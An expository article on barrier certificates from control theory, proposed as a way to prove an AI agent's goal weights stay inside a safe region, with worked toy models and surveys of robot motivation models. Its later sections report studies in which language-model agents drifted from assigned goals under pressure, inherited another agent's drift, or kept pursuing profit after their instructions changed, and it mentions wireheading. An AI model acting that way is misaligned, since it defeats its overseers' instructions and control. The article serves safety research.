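# Barrier certificates for keeping an AI agent's goals inside a safe region

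## Goals as a changing state, and what it means for a set to be invariant

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a moving system safe. Its value is zero or less at every state where the system may start, and positive at every state the designer wants to rule out. If the value can never rise above zero as the system moves from a permitted start, the system can never reach a forbidden state. The method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Prajna and Jadbabaie first used it to verify safety in 2004, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, and engineers have since applied methods derived from it to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

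A newer and much more speculative idea is to treat an AI agent's goals as a state that changes over time. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that acts on its own to pursue an objective. If its goals can shift while it works, its designer would like a proof that they never shift past some limit. The mathematics for such a proof exists for systems with a known law of motion, but applying it to goals is still mostly a proposal.

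### State, update rule and trajectory

The state of a bath with the tap running and the plug out can be described by one number, the depth of the water, d, in centimetres. If the tap adds 2 cm a minute and the drain removes a tenth of the depth each minute, the depth changes at a rate of 2 − 0.1d cm a minute.

The depth is the *state* of this system, meaning the number (or, in larger systems, the list of numbers) needed at one moment to work out what comes next. The formula 2 − 0.1d is the *update rule*, usually written f. A *trajectory* is the series of depths that results from following the rule from some starting depth. At 20 cm the tap and the drain balance, so the rate is zero and the depth stays the same, which makes 20 cm an *equilibrium*.

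Suppose the rim is 30 cm high. At that depth the rate is 2 − 3 = −1, so the water is falling. A bath that starts anywhere below the rim will therefore never overflow, and the set of depths up to 30 cm is an *invariant set*, which means that no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. The set of depths up to 15 cm is not invariant, because at 15 cm the water is still rising by half a centimetre a minute. *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the field by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), defines safety as invariance. A system is safe with respect to a set if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there for as long as the trajectory exists. Control theorists call such a set "forward invariant" because the definition covers only the future, so a trajectory may have entered the set from outside.

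An agent's *goal state* is a list of numbers that describes its goals at one moment, such as the weights it gives to finishing the task, following instructions and saving money. The update rule determines how those weights change. It may be a rate, as with the bath, or a step from one state to the next, as when an agent revises its notes after each job. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes self-improving agents using a stepwise rule. The rule is a function that takes the agent's current components, the record of its last task and the feedback on it, and returns the components for the next task. Those components are the language model, memory, tools and workflow. They do not include goals, so anyone who wanted a goal state would still have to work out how to extract one.

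### Model A

An invented example makes the idea concrete. Nobody measured Model A on a real agent, and its only merit is that a reader can check every claim about it by hand. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1, the weight that an agent gives to a goal its designer did not intend. At 0 the unintended goal has no influence and at 1 it has taken over completely. The weight changes at the rate

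x(1 − x)(x − 0.4).

The factor x makes the rate zero when the unintended goal is absent, so the goal cannot arise from nothing. The factor 1 − x stops the weight from rising above 1. The factor x − 0.4 sets a tipping point at 0.4. The unintended goal fades below that point, where the factor is negative, and grows above it, where the factor is positive, until no other goal is left.

| Weight x | Rate of change |
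|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.027 |
| 0.3 | −0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 |
| 0.7 | +0.063 |
| 1 | 0 |

The equilibria are 0, 0.4 and 1. A small push away from 0 dies out, whereas a small push in either direction away from 0.4 grows.

Suppose the designer wants the weight never to exceed 0.3. At x = 0.3 the rate is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.021, so a state that reaches the limit moves back down. At the lower end, x = 0, the rate is zero and the state does not move. The set x ≤ 0.3 is therefore invariant. The set x ≤ 0.5 is not, because at 0.5 the rate is +0.025 and the state keeps rising. Trajectories that start at 0.4 or below do remain in x ≤ 0.5, but a set is invariant only if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

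A set can be invariant without being desirable. The set from 0.4 to 1 is also invariant under this rule, so an agent that starts there can never recover.

### Reading invariance at the boundary

Both conclusions about Model A required only the rate at one or two points, without solving for x as a function of time. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo generalized this approach in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

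One of his theorems describes the region by a function φ of the state, with φ ≤ 0 inside the region and φ = 0 on its boundary. If φ is falling at every boundary point as the state moves, then no trajectory leaves the region. A trajectory is continuous, so to leave, it must pass through a moment when φ is zero and after which φ is positive. This can't happen if φ is falling at that moment. For Model A, the natural choice is φ = x − 0.3, which changes at the same rate as x, so we only need to check that its rate of change at the boundary, −0.021, is negative. With two goal weights the boundary is a curve, and with three it is a surface, so we have to show that φ falls at infinitely many points. Most of the work in later methods is showing this with algebra.

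A set can also be invariant when the rate at the boundary is exactly zero. In Model A, the set x ≤ 0.4 is invariant because a state at 0.4 stays there and a state below it falls. Ames and colleagues give a version of Nagumo's theorem that covers this case, in which the region is invariant exactly when φ is not rising at any point on the boundary. (They write the safe region as h ≥ 0, where h = −φ.) This version needs two conditions, and a simple counterexample shows why each is necessary.

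The first condition is that the update rule must not change too abruptly between nearby states, so that each starting state has only one possible future. For example, a rule might keep the state x fixed when x ≤ 0 and increase it at the rate √x when x > 0. The rate at zero is zero, so the set x ≤ 0 passes the test. But the trajectory x = t²/4 also obeys the rule, and it starts at zero and immediately leaves the set. Nagumo's paper excludes such rules by requiring that the rates at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states, an inequality now usually named after Rudolf Lipschitz. Model A satisfies it, as does any polynomial rule on a bounded range.

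The other proviso is that φ must have a non-zero slope at the boundary. For example, Model A leaves the set x ≤ 0.5. If we describe this set by φ = (x − 0.5)³, the slope of φ is zero at the boundary, so its rate of change there is 3(0.5 − 0.5)² × 0.025 = 0. The set therefore passes the test even though the state leaves it. If we use φ = x − 0.5 instead, the rate of change is 0.025, and the set correctly fails the test.

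Others rediscovered Nagumo's result several times. Ames and colleagues say that Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis did so around 1970, and that the inventors of barrier certificates seem to have done so again in the 2000s. A barrier certificate is roughly Nagumo's function φ, except that the line where φ equals zero can lie anywhere between the starting states and the forbidden ones.

The same check appears in a model of AI alignment in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which represents an agent's alignment as a proportion τ between 0 and 1. Human verification of strength T raises τ and drift of strength D lowers it, so τ changes at the rate T(1 − τ) − Dτ. The rate is T at τ = 0, which is never negative, and −D at τ = 1, which is never positive, so the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant. This guarantees very little, because without verification τ decays exponentially towards zero while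 staying inside the interval. A designer would want τ to stay at or above some floor c. The same check at τ = c shows that the floor holds exactly when c is at most T/(T + D). If verification is three times as strong as drift, the highest such floor is 0.75. The rate law is an assumption of the model, so this figure illustrates the method and is not evidence about any existing agent.

### Staying inside, settling down, and testing

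The older and more famous question in control theory is whether a system settles. The standard tool, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a function that works like stored energy. It is zero at the target equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every trajectory, so the state has to approach the target. Ames and colleagues relate settling to invariance through a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced for programs in 1977. Invariance is a safety property, which means that bad things do not happen, while settling at a point is a liveness property, which means that good things eventually happen.

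Invariance and convergence do not imply each other. A frictionless pendulum stays within its swing forever but never comes to rest. A shower may settle at a comfortable 38 degrees after first running hot enough to scald. Similarly, an agent's goals could depart from the intended ones for a week before returning, and that week may be what matters.

A Lyapunov function can prove safety if some level of its "energy" lies wholly inside the safe region. Ames and colleagues object that this proves more than is needed, because it makes every lower level invariant too. In Model A, the weight x itself serves as a Lyapunov function below 0.4, so x ≤ 0.3 is invariant, and so are x ≤ 0.2, x ≤ 0.05 and every smaller set. Under a different rule, the weight might move between 0.05 and 0.2 as the agent's work varies. No Lyapunov function can show that it settles at zero, because it never does, but the weight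 still stays within the limit of 0.3, which is all that safety requires.

The other obvious alternative is to run the system many times and check whether any run goes wrong. Prajna (2005) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, that simulation can never prove a system safe, because a continuous state has infinitely many possible values and the runs tried may miss the bad ones. Suppose an engineer believes that every start up to 0.401 is safe in Model A and tries a hundred random starts from that range. Only starts above 0.4 go wrong, about one in 400, so the chance that all hundred runs look fine is about 78 per cent. Even a run that starts at 0.401 looks harmless for a long while. The weight rises only to about 0.411 after ten units of time and takes around nineteen to reach 0.5, so an engineer who stops at ten will probably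 record a success. Checking the sign of x − 0.4 reveals the fault immediately.

Another way to cover all starting states at once is to compute the full set of states that the system could reach. This is generally intractable for complicated update rules, and barrier certificates are attractive because they avoid the computation. Like simulation, however, they require a known update rule. Testing the actual system does not, which is an advantage when the system is a language model and nobody can write the rule down.

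### Why anyone would want this for goals

An agent's goals need confining only if they can change. Many current agents continue to learn after release, keep a memory that affects later decisions, or rewrite their own tools and instructions, and any of these may change their goals. There is some evidence that agents' behaviour shifts. Shao and colleagues saw one coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it had built up a memory of past work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that many recent models resist direct pressure to abandon a goal but drift when they take over the work of a weaker agent that has already drifted.

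Goals may not correct themselves as beliefs often do. Qian (2026) argues in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* that evidence gives beliefs a target to move towards, but the world provides no such target for goals, so whatever holds them in place has to come from a controller or from selection among agents. A familiar counterargument is that a capable agent will guard its own goals, since it would achieve less of what it now wants if it came to want something else. This is most plausible for an agent with one clear goal. It is less reassuring for an agent that balances several learned goals, because its understanding of each may shift as it learns, and it is not reassuring at all if the agent is guarding the wrong goal.

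An invariant set would address the worry by limiting how far the agent's goals can change. The goals can still change within the set, which a learning agent may need.

Present practice is far from this hope. For physical systems, the theorems are established and engineers have laws of motion accurate enough to apply them to, although a proof about the equations holds for the machine only to the extent that the equations describe it. AI researchers have begun to use the same vocabulary. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, propose treating a deployed model as a dynamical system with a permitted region, and they tried a supervisory layer of this kind in small talk, in-home autism therapy and schools. They acknowledge that it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because one can only estimate the state of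 a conversation and social norms are hard to state exactly. *BarrierSteer* (2026) is closer to the mathematical method, since it uses learned barrier functions to steer a language model's internal activity, but it aims to make output safe and does not represent goals.

Nobody appears to have published a polynomial barrier certificate for the goals of a deployed agent. Such a certificate would need a measurable goal state and a justified update rule, both of which are only assumptions in Model A.

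## Mathematical models of how an agent's goals change

Several groups have written update rules for the goals of robots, simulated animals and AI systems in general, but they chose the rules rather than inferring them from an agent's behaviour. Researchers who study language models have measured how far an agent strays from its assigned goal, but they have not yet derived an update rule from those measurements.

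### A robot that divides its attention

The most fully developed example is in *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* (Reverdy, Vasilopoulos and Koditschek, 2021). The robot has two tasks, each to drive to a radio beacon. Its *motivation state* consists of three weights: m₁ and m₂ are the fractions of its attention on the two tasks, and u is the fraction on neither. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the possible states fill a triangle, called a *simplex*.

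The weights set the robot's velocity, which is m₁ times a velocity towards beacon 1 plus m₂ times a velocity towards beacon 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the robot heads for a point three-tenths of the way from beacon 1 to beacon 2.

Each task also has a positive value, v₁ or v₂, which represents its current urgency. The weights then change as follows:

rate of m₁ = v₁u − m₁(1/v₁ − v₁u + σm₂)

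rate of m₂ = v₂u − m₂(1/v₂ − v₂u + σm₁)

The equations come from research on how biological swarms make decisions. The term v₁u moves idle attention to task 1, faster when the task is urgent. Inside the bracket, 1/v₁ makes attention lapse, faster when the task has less value. The term −v₁u counteracts this lapse, because attention already on task 1 attracts more. Attention on task 2 suppresses attention on task 1, and the constant σ determines how strongly.

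If both tasks have the same value v, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference m₁ − m₂ changes at a rate of (vu − 1/v) times its current size. The difference shrinks and the robot dithers when vu is less than 1/v, while a small lead grows and the robot commits to one task when vu is greater. With σ = 10, as in the robot experiments, and v = 1, the robot settles with weights of 0.217 on each task and 0.566 on neither. At the same σ, it commits to one task once v exceeds about 1.45.

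The values depend on where the robot is. If d₁ is its distance from beacon 1, then v₁ changes at the rate (v\*d₁ − v₁)/ε. This moves v₁ towards a target, v\*d₁, that is proportional to the distance, and a smaller ε makes v₁ follow the target more closely. (The equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push v₁ away from its target, so the sign here follows the paper's description instead.) As the robot nears beacon 1, that beacon's task loses value and the neglected task gains value, so the robot eventually turns round.

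In *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, Reverdy and Koditschek (2017) worked out when this alternation continues. If σ is greater than 6, ε is small enough and v\* is large enough, the system has a stable *limit cycle*, a closed loop of states that repeats forever and attracts nearby trajectories. The proof relies on a conjecture they did not prove, and it applies to a robot that can move freely in any direction over open ground.

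The 2021 experiments used two kinds of robot, the wheeled Turtlebot and the four-legged Minitaur. In two of the five experiments, a Turtlebot received a noisy artificial signal indicating which beacon to visit, and it changed course accordingly both with and without obstacles. In the other three, a robot patrolled between the beacons without a signal: a Minitaur indoors, a Turtlebot among obstacles, and a Minitaur on a grass field in a Philadelphia park. All three kept alternating between the beacons, although the theorem does not cover obstacles or legged robots. The patrolling Turtlebot never came closer than about two metres to a beacon.

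The cycle was more regular in the weights than in the robots' paths. Reverdy and colleagues think this is because a computer calculates the weights directly from the equations, whereas a robot's body follows its equations only approximately. A designed goal state has an advantage here because the designer knows its update rule exactly.

The theorem guarantees that the agent alternates repeatedly between goals, but not that its weights stay inside a chosen region. A patrol robot, for example, is supposed to shift most of its attention from one task to the other and back. The whole triangle is invariant, which can be checked on its three sides. When m₁ = 0, its rate of change is v₁u, which is never negative, and the same holds for m₂. When u = 0, its rate of change is m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂ + 2σm₁m₂, which is positive. This invariance only keeps the weights between 0 and 1, so a designer who wanted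 m₂ never to exceed 0.8 would need a separate proof. Because the cycle is stable, nearby trajectories stay near it, but the theorem doesn't specify how near or which weights the cycle passes through.

For fixed values, the law is a polynomial of degree two in the weights. When the values vary, it is no longer polynomial, because it contains the terms 1/v₁ and 1/v₂ and because distance involves a square root. Multiplying every rate in the system by v₁v₂ removes the fractions. This changes how fast the state moves but not its path, so the invariant sets remain the same. Removing the square root takes more work. One option is to use squared distances, which would produce a slightly different controller.

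### Competing needs as valleys in a landscape

Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, modelled an animal or robot with two conflicting needs, such as hunger and thirst. The group, at the University of Sheffield, describes the agent's motivation by a single number, ρ. Let 0 stand for eating and 1 for drinking. The number moves like a ball rolling through a landscape with a valley near each end. The height of the landscape at ρ is

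V(ρ) = ρ²(1 − ρ)² + aρ² + b(1 − ρ)²,

where a is the strength of hunger and b the strength of thirst. The ball rolls downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, and random jolts disturb it. A stronger thirst raises the landscape at the eating end, which makes that valley shallower.

When there are no jolts and both drives are zero, ρ changes at the rate 4ρ(1 − ρ)(ρ − 0.5), with time measured in suitable units. This is Model A with a different speed and a tipping point at 0.5 instead of 0.4, so its form has a precedent in research on motivation.

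Suppose the animal is not hungry, so a = 0, and its thirst, b, increases. The rate at ρ = 0.3 is then 1.4(b − 0.12), so whether the set ρ ≤ 0.3 is invariant depends on whether b exceeds 0.12.

| Thirst b | Bottom of the eating valley | Top of the ridge | Rate at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.168 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.444 | −0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.362 | −0.028 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
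| 0.15 | none | none | +0.042 |

The set is invariant as long as b is at most 0.12. When b exceeds 0.125, the eating valley disappears and the state moves to drinking wherever it started. So the current value of ρ determines its future values only if the drives are constant.

In the full model, the drives change as the agent's body loses energy or heat. The model converts each quantity's shortfall from its desired level into a drive. The motion of ρ is a cubic polynomial when the drives are fixed, but the researchers' simulation uses an S-shaped curve for the conversion, so the full system is not polynomial.

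Noise weakens any guarantee further, because it can carry the ball over the ridge even when the landscape does not change. By the researchers' formula, the expected wait for a crossing grows exponentially with the ridge's height divided by the noise variance. With both drives at zero, reducing the noise from 0.12, the level in one of their simulations, to 0.06 would make the wait about 450,000 times longer. A longer wait may be reassuring in practice, but invariance requires that the ball never cross.

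The Sheffield group chose this landscape as a convenient example and did not fit it to data from animals. In one simulation, the agent set out for food in a cold part of an arena and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip. Real animals show similar hesitation. The resemblance is encouraging but only qualitative, and many other landscapes with two valleys would produce the same behavior.

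### Alignment that people have to maintain

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models alignment as a proportion, τ, that changes at the rate T(1 − τ) − Dτ and so stays between 0 and 1. T is the human time spent steering and checking AI systems. D is a sensitivity, η, multiplied by the gap between the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check. If the second share is larger, D is zero. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 when T is 0.1 and at about 0.56 when T is 0.5.

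The boundary check shows that an earlier equation in the same work does not keep alignment, τ, between 0 and 1. In that equation, τ changes at a rate equal to human safety effort plus the alignment inherited from training data, minus η times the gap. Because τ does not appear in this rate, it can rise above 1 when effort and inheritance outweigh drift, or fall below 0 when drift is stronger. The factors 1 − τ and τ in the later equation keep it within this range.

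If T and D are constant, the law is linear in τ and therefore polynomial. But D does not stay constant in the model. People learn to check AI systems by doing routine work, which automation removes. As their experience declines, checking becomes more expensive, the gap widens and D rises. A floor on alignment that holds today can therefore fail later, and predicting τ also requires knowing the stock of human experience and the scale of computing. The economists assumed these relationships and did not estimate them. Also, τ describes the alignment of AI systems in general rather than the goals of one agent.

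### When the weights stay the same but the goals change

All three models describe goals by numbers whose meaning is fixed. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They offer no equations, but they distinguish several ways an agent's goals can change. One is *motivation drift*, a change in what the agent wants, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. They argue that this happens in people because things that predict a reward, such as money, become rewarding in themselves. In a model with goal weights, motivation drift is a change in the weights.

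An agent that learns will revise its concepts, which Herd and colleagues call *representation drift*, and this can change its behaviour even if its goals are hard-wired. It might, for example, decide that cows are pets and start protecting them, without any change in the weight it gives to protecting pets. Hard-wiring the goals would fix the weights and so make every set of weights invariant. A certificate for the weights would therefore still be valid, but it would not detect the change in behaviour.

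Hard-wiring may even make representation drift more dangerous. Herd and colleagues suggest that people are partly protected by their ability to acquire new goals. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may keep helping after losing their faith, because helping has become a goal in its own right. An agent with fixed goals would lack this protection. The chapter does not test this hypothesis about people, but the case of the cows does not depend on it. A full goal state would have to include both the weights and the concepts they refer to.

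Herd and colleagues also consider *wireheading*, in which an agent deliberately alters its own reward system or its picture of the world so that its goals seem easier to achieve. They accept that in theory an agent would guard its present goals, but point out that predicting every plan's full consequences may take too much computation, so a practical agent is likely to take shortcuts. In a mathematical model, wireheading makes the update rule depend on the agent's own choices.

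### Measurements of goal drift in language-model agents

None of these models came from observing a language model. The best starting point for that is an experiment in *Technical Report* (2025), in which Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents in charge of an investment portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives at the start, told it either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The agent had to choose between stocks that served one goal and stocks that served the other. It could buy and sell at each time step, which represented a quarter of a year.

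The experimenters then pressured the agent towards the opposite goal. An agent told to cut emissions might receive emails from unhappy investors or read news of more profitable rivals, but no message contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The main drift score compares each run under pressure with a run without it. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its available budget into stocks that suit its goal when there is no pressure, and 60 per cent when there is, the score is 0.2.

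The experiment tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in the hardest setting.

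In other runs, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal as a means to its real one, then switch back. The longer it pursued the opposite goal, the more it drifted. Arike and colleagues found some evidence that agents repeated earlier patterns more as the record of their actions grew.

In 2026, Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with newer models and ten runs per condition. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, stayed close to zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then asked each model to take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

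A harder test began with 32 steps on a temporary goal, then had GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the investments they had inherited. Menon and colleagues also ran the takeover test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue of patients. The effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

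The scores may not measure goals. Arike and colleagues state that they study behaviour and make no claims about internal states. An agent that fails to sell old stocks might have changed its goal or misunderstood an instruction. Some researchers instead look for directions in the network's internal activity to use as coordinates.

### Why a drift score is not yet a state

Menon and colleagues call their drift score "state-based", meaning that it depends on the agent's present investments and not on a running total. An agent that corrects itself can therefore return to a score of zero. In control theory, a state must also determine what happens next, or at least the probability of each possible outcome.

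Their score is 0.5 − 0.5(A − M)/N, where A is the amount in stocks that suit the goal, M is the amount in stocks that do not, and N is the total budget. It does not distinguish an agent with half its budget in each kind of stock from one that has invested nothing, since both score 0.5, but only the first needs to sell stocks to meet its goal. The takeover tests suggest that this difference matters, since many models could buy the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones.

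Model B, the second invented example, makes the point exactly. It has two variables, x and y, both measured from the intended goal state, which is therefore x = 0, y = 0. They change at the rates

rate of x = −x + 2y

rate of y = −2x − y + y³.

Suppose an observer records only x and sees that it is 0.5. If y is 0, x is changing at −0.5, towards its intended value. If y is 0.5, x is changing at +0.5, away from it. Because x is the same in both cases, no function of x alone can be the update rule. The state consists of x and y together, so x alone is only a score.

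A score has its own update rule only if any two situations with the same score lead to the same next score. The takeover experiments suggest that drift scores may not meet this condition. Menon and colleagues had GPT-5-mini continue the same inherited run under two versions of the system prompt, one of which stated explicitly that the agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. The model consistently returned to its goal with that sentence and struggled to without it. Because the inherited run was the same in both cases, the score at takeover could not predict this difference.

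Someone might object that the prompt is a fixed part of the update rule, not part of the state. The results also varied considerably between runs of the same model, which could be chance. A cleaner test would give one model, under one prompt, two different histories that end at the same score, and compare the outcomes over many runs. If the outcomes differed systematically between the two histories, the score would be leaving out something that affects what happens next.

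The usual remedy is to add variables. In Model B, an observer who knows both x and its rate of change can recover y, which is half their sum. An observer of a language-model agent could similarly record several past scores, but nothing guarantees that a few will be enough. The agent's full text record, its stored memory and the condition of the simulated market would together form a genuine state, but that state would have many thousands of components, and nobody has a polynomial that describes how it changes.

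*Drift No More?* (2025) comes closest to giving an update rule for a language model's drift. It treats drift over a long conversation as a bounded random process in which restoring forces pull the model's behaviour towards a stable equilibrium. The simplest rule of this type moves a score a fixed fraction of the way back to its equilibrium at each turn, then adds a random disturbance. This rule would suit barrier certificates well because it is linear. But it assumes that only the present score matters, which the takeover results make doubtful for agents that inherit or accumulate a long history.

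### Drift and legitimate adaptation

Even with a good state and an accurate rule, the designer still has to decide which changes count as drift. This was easy in the stock-market experiments, because the experimenters had set up two incompatible goals and knew which one they had assigned. It is less clear in ordinary work, because an agent that breaks a task into parts has to revise those parts as circumstances change.

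*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that current testing has no general criterion for goal drift. Researchers have proposed several measures, including goal-drift indices, but none is yet standard. In one of the paper's examples, a military system changes its priorities during an operation, and an outside observer cannot tell whether it responded properly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

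If the safe region is defined by observed priorities alone, both changes move the system to the same point, so the designer must permit both or forbid both. Adding the agent's information and current instructions to the state could distinguish the two changes.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues shows why the instructions belong there. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. These agents had hardly moved from the original goal, so a safe region around that goal would have counted their behaviour as a success.

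To find out why an agent's priorities changed, Richard and colleagues recommend running it repeatedly from the same memory to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, then altering individual memories to see which of them produces the new behaviour. This may trace the change to a particular intelligence report. Someone who knows what the commander wanted must still judge whether the report justified the change.

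## The conditions a barrier certificate must meet

Once a designer has chosen a goal state, an update rule and the goal states to rule out, a barrier certificate refers to three sets of states. The *starting set* holds every state in which the agent may begin, and the *unsafe set* holds every state it must never reach. The *domain* holds every state under consideration, such as 0 to 1 for the weight in Model A, and contains the other two sets.

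The certificate B must be differentiable, at most zero on the starting set, and positive on the unsafe set. It may have either sign on the remaining states. Proving safety also requires a condition on how fast B changes as the state moves, because the sign conditions don't account for motion.

To find that rate, take the slope of B in each variable (the list of these slopes is the *gradient*), multiply each slope by the rate at which its variable changes, and add the results. For Model B, let B = x² + y² − 0.25, which is zero on a circle of radius 0.5 around the intended goal state. The slopes are 2x and 2y, so

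rate of B = 2x(−x + 2y) + 2y(−2x − y + y³) = −2x² − 2y² + 2y⁴.

If y is between −1 and 1, the rate is never positive, so a goal state that starts within 0.5 of the intended one stays within 0.5 of it. The rate is +24 at x = 0, y = 2, so the argument depends on the choice of domain.

A certificate generally covers a trajectory only until it leaves the domain. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) states this limit as a theorem. In this example, the domain can be the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. To leave the square, the state would first have to cross the circle of radius 0.5 inside it, which it cannot do.

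### Three conditions on the rate

Let b(t) be the value of B at time t along a trajectory that begins in the starting set, so b(0) ≤ 0. Researchers have used several conditions to guarantee that b never becomes positive.

The simplest condition is the *everywhere condition*, which requires the rate of B to be at most zero throughout the domain. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced it in 2004. The proof is that b never rises, so it never exceeds b(0), which is at most zero.

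The *boundary condition* requires the rate to be strictly negative, but only where B = 0. Nagumo's argument proves that this is enough, because b cannot rise through zero at a moment when it is falling.

*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013) proposed a third condition, the *λ condition*. It requires B's rate of change to be at most λB throughout the domain, where λ is a constant. If λ is negative, B may rise while it is below zero, but the maximum permitted rate falls to zero as B approaches zero.

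To prove that this is enough, multiply b by e^(−λt). The product changes at the rate e^(−λt) × (rate of b − λb), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value, b(0). Therefore

b(t) ≤ b(0)e^(λt) ≤ 0.

This is a *comparison argument* because it compares b with the solution of a simpler equation. If z starts at b(0) and changes at exactly the rate λz, then z(t) = b(0)e^(λt), and b can never exceed z.

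The argument also works if λ is a polynomial in the state. λ then varies with time along a trajectory, so the integral of λ from time 0 to t replaces λt. A polynomial stays bounded along a continuous trajectory over any finite time, so the integral is finite, the exponential is positive, and b still cannot exceed zero.

The right-hand side can be even more general. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) builds on a classical theorem that compares b with the solution of any equation in which z changes at the rate η(z). The theorem requires η to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which excludes functions such as √z.

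In one of their examples, the state circles the origin and spirals outwards towards a circle of radius 1. If B is the squared distance from the origin minus 1, the printed equations give

rate of B = −B + B³.

This B fails the everywhere condition because it rises inside the circle, and it fails the boundary condition because its rate on the circle is zero. It satisfies the λ condition with λ = B² − 1, since λB then equals the rate. (The comparison function printed beside the equations has the opposite sign, which does not fit them inside the circle.) The state keeps getting closer to the barrier but never crosses it.

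### Why the boundary condition must be strict

Prajna and Jadbabaie wrote the boundary condition with "at most zero" rather than "less than zero". *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Lewis, Zuliani and Soudjani, 2023) repeats that form, while Abate and colleagues use the strict inequality.

A one-variable system shows that the weaker form is not enough. Let x increase at the constant rate 1, let the starting set run from −1 to 0 and the unsafe set from 1 to 2, and take B = x³. Then B is at most zero on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set, as required. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0, so the weaker form holds. But a state that starts at −1 passes through 0 and enters the unsafe set after two units of time.

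The slope of B is zero at the barrier, as it was for (x − 0.5)³ in Nagumo's test. The everywhere condition correctly rules out this B, because 3x² is positive on both sides of zero. The proof of the everywhere condition given above is therefore still valid, although Prajna and Jadbabaie derived that condition as a special case of the faulty one.

The λ condition does not need a strict inequality. For B = x³, it requires 3x² ≤ λx³, so λ must be at least 3/x when x is just above zero. That bound grows without limit as x approaches zero, while any polynomial λ stays bounded there, so this B also fails the condition.

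### A certificate for Model A

In Model A, the weight x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − 0.4). Let the starting set be x ≤ 0.3, the unsafe set x > 0.3, and the domain 0 to 1. The obvious candidate is B = x − 0.3, which changes at the same rate as x.

The boundary condition holds, since the rate at x = 0.3 is −0.021. The everywhere condition fails, because x grows between 0.4 and 1.

No constant λ works for this B. At x = 0 the rate is zero and B is −0.3, so the condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.3λ and λ cannot be positive. At x = 1 the rate is again zero but B is 0.7, so λ cannot be negative. That leaves λ = 0, which turns the λ condition into the everywhere condition, which this B fails.

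The polynomial λ = 0.8x does work, because

rate of B = 0.8x·B − x[(x − 0.3)² + 0.07].

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The bracketed expression is always positive and x is never negative, so the rate is at most 0.8x·B throughout the domain, as the λ condition requires.

Choosing a different B would not remove all of the difficulty with constants. The state does not change at an equilibrium, so the rate of change of every B is zero there and the condition becomes 0 ≤ λB. B must be positive in the unsafe set, so if that set contains an equilibrium, no negative constant λ can satisfy the condition. Model A has such an equilibrium at x = 1, where the unintended goal has taken over completely. So does any model in which a bad goal can become locked in.

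A different B can meet the everywhere condition. Let B be zero at x = 0.3 and have slope (0.4 − x)(1 − x)⁶, so it rises until x = 0.4 and then falls. It is about 0.00045 at x = 0.4 and still about 0.00015 at x = 1, so it is positive on the whole unsafe set. Its rate of change over time is −x(1 − x)⁷(x − 0.4)², which is never positive. But this B is a polynomial of degree eight, whereas x − 0.3 has degree one.

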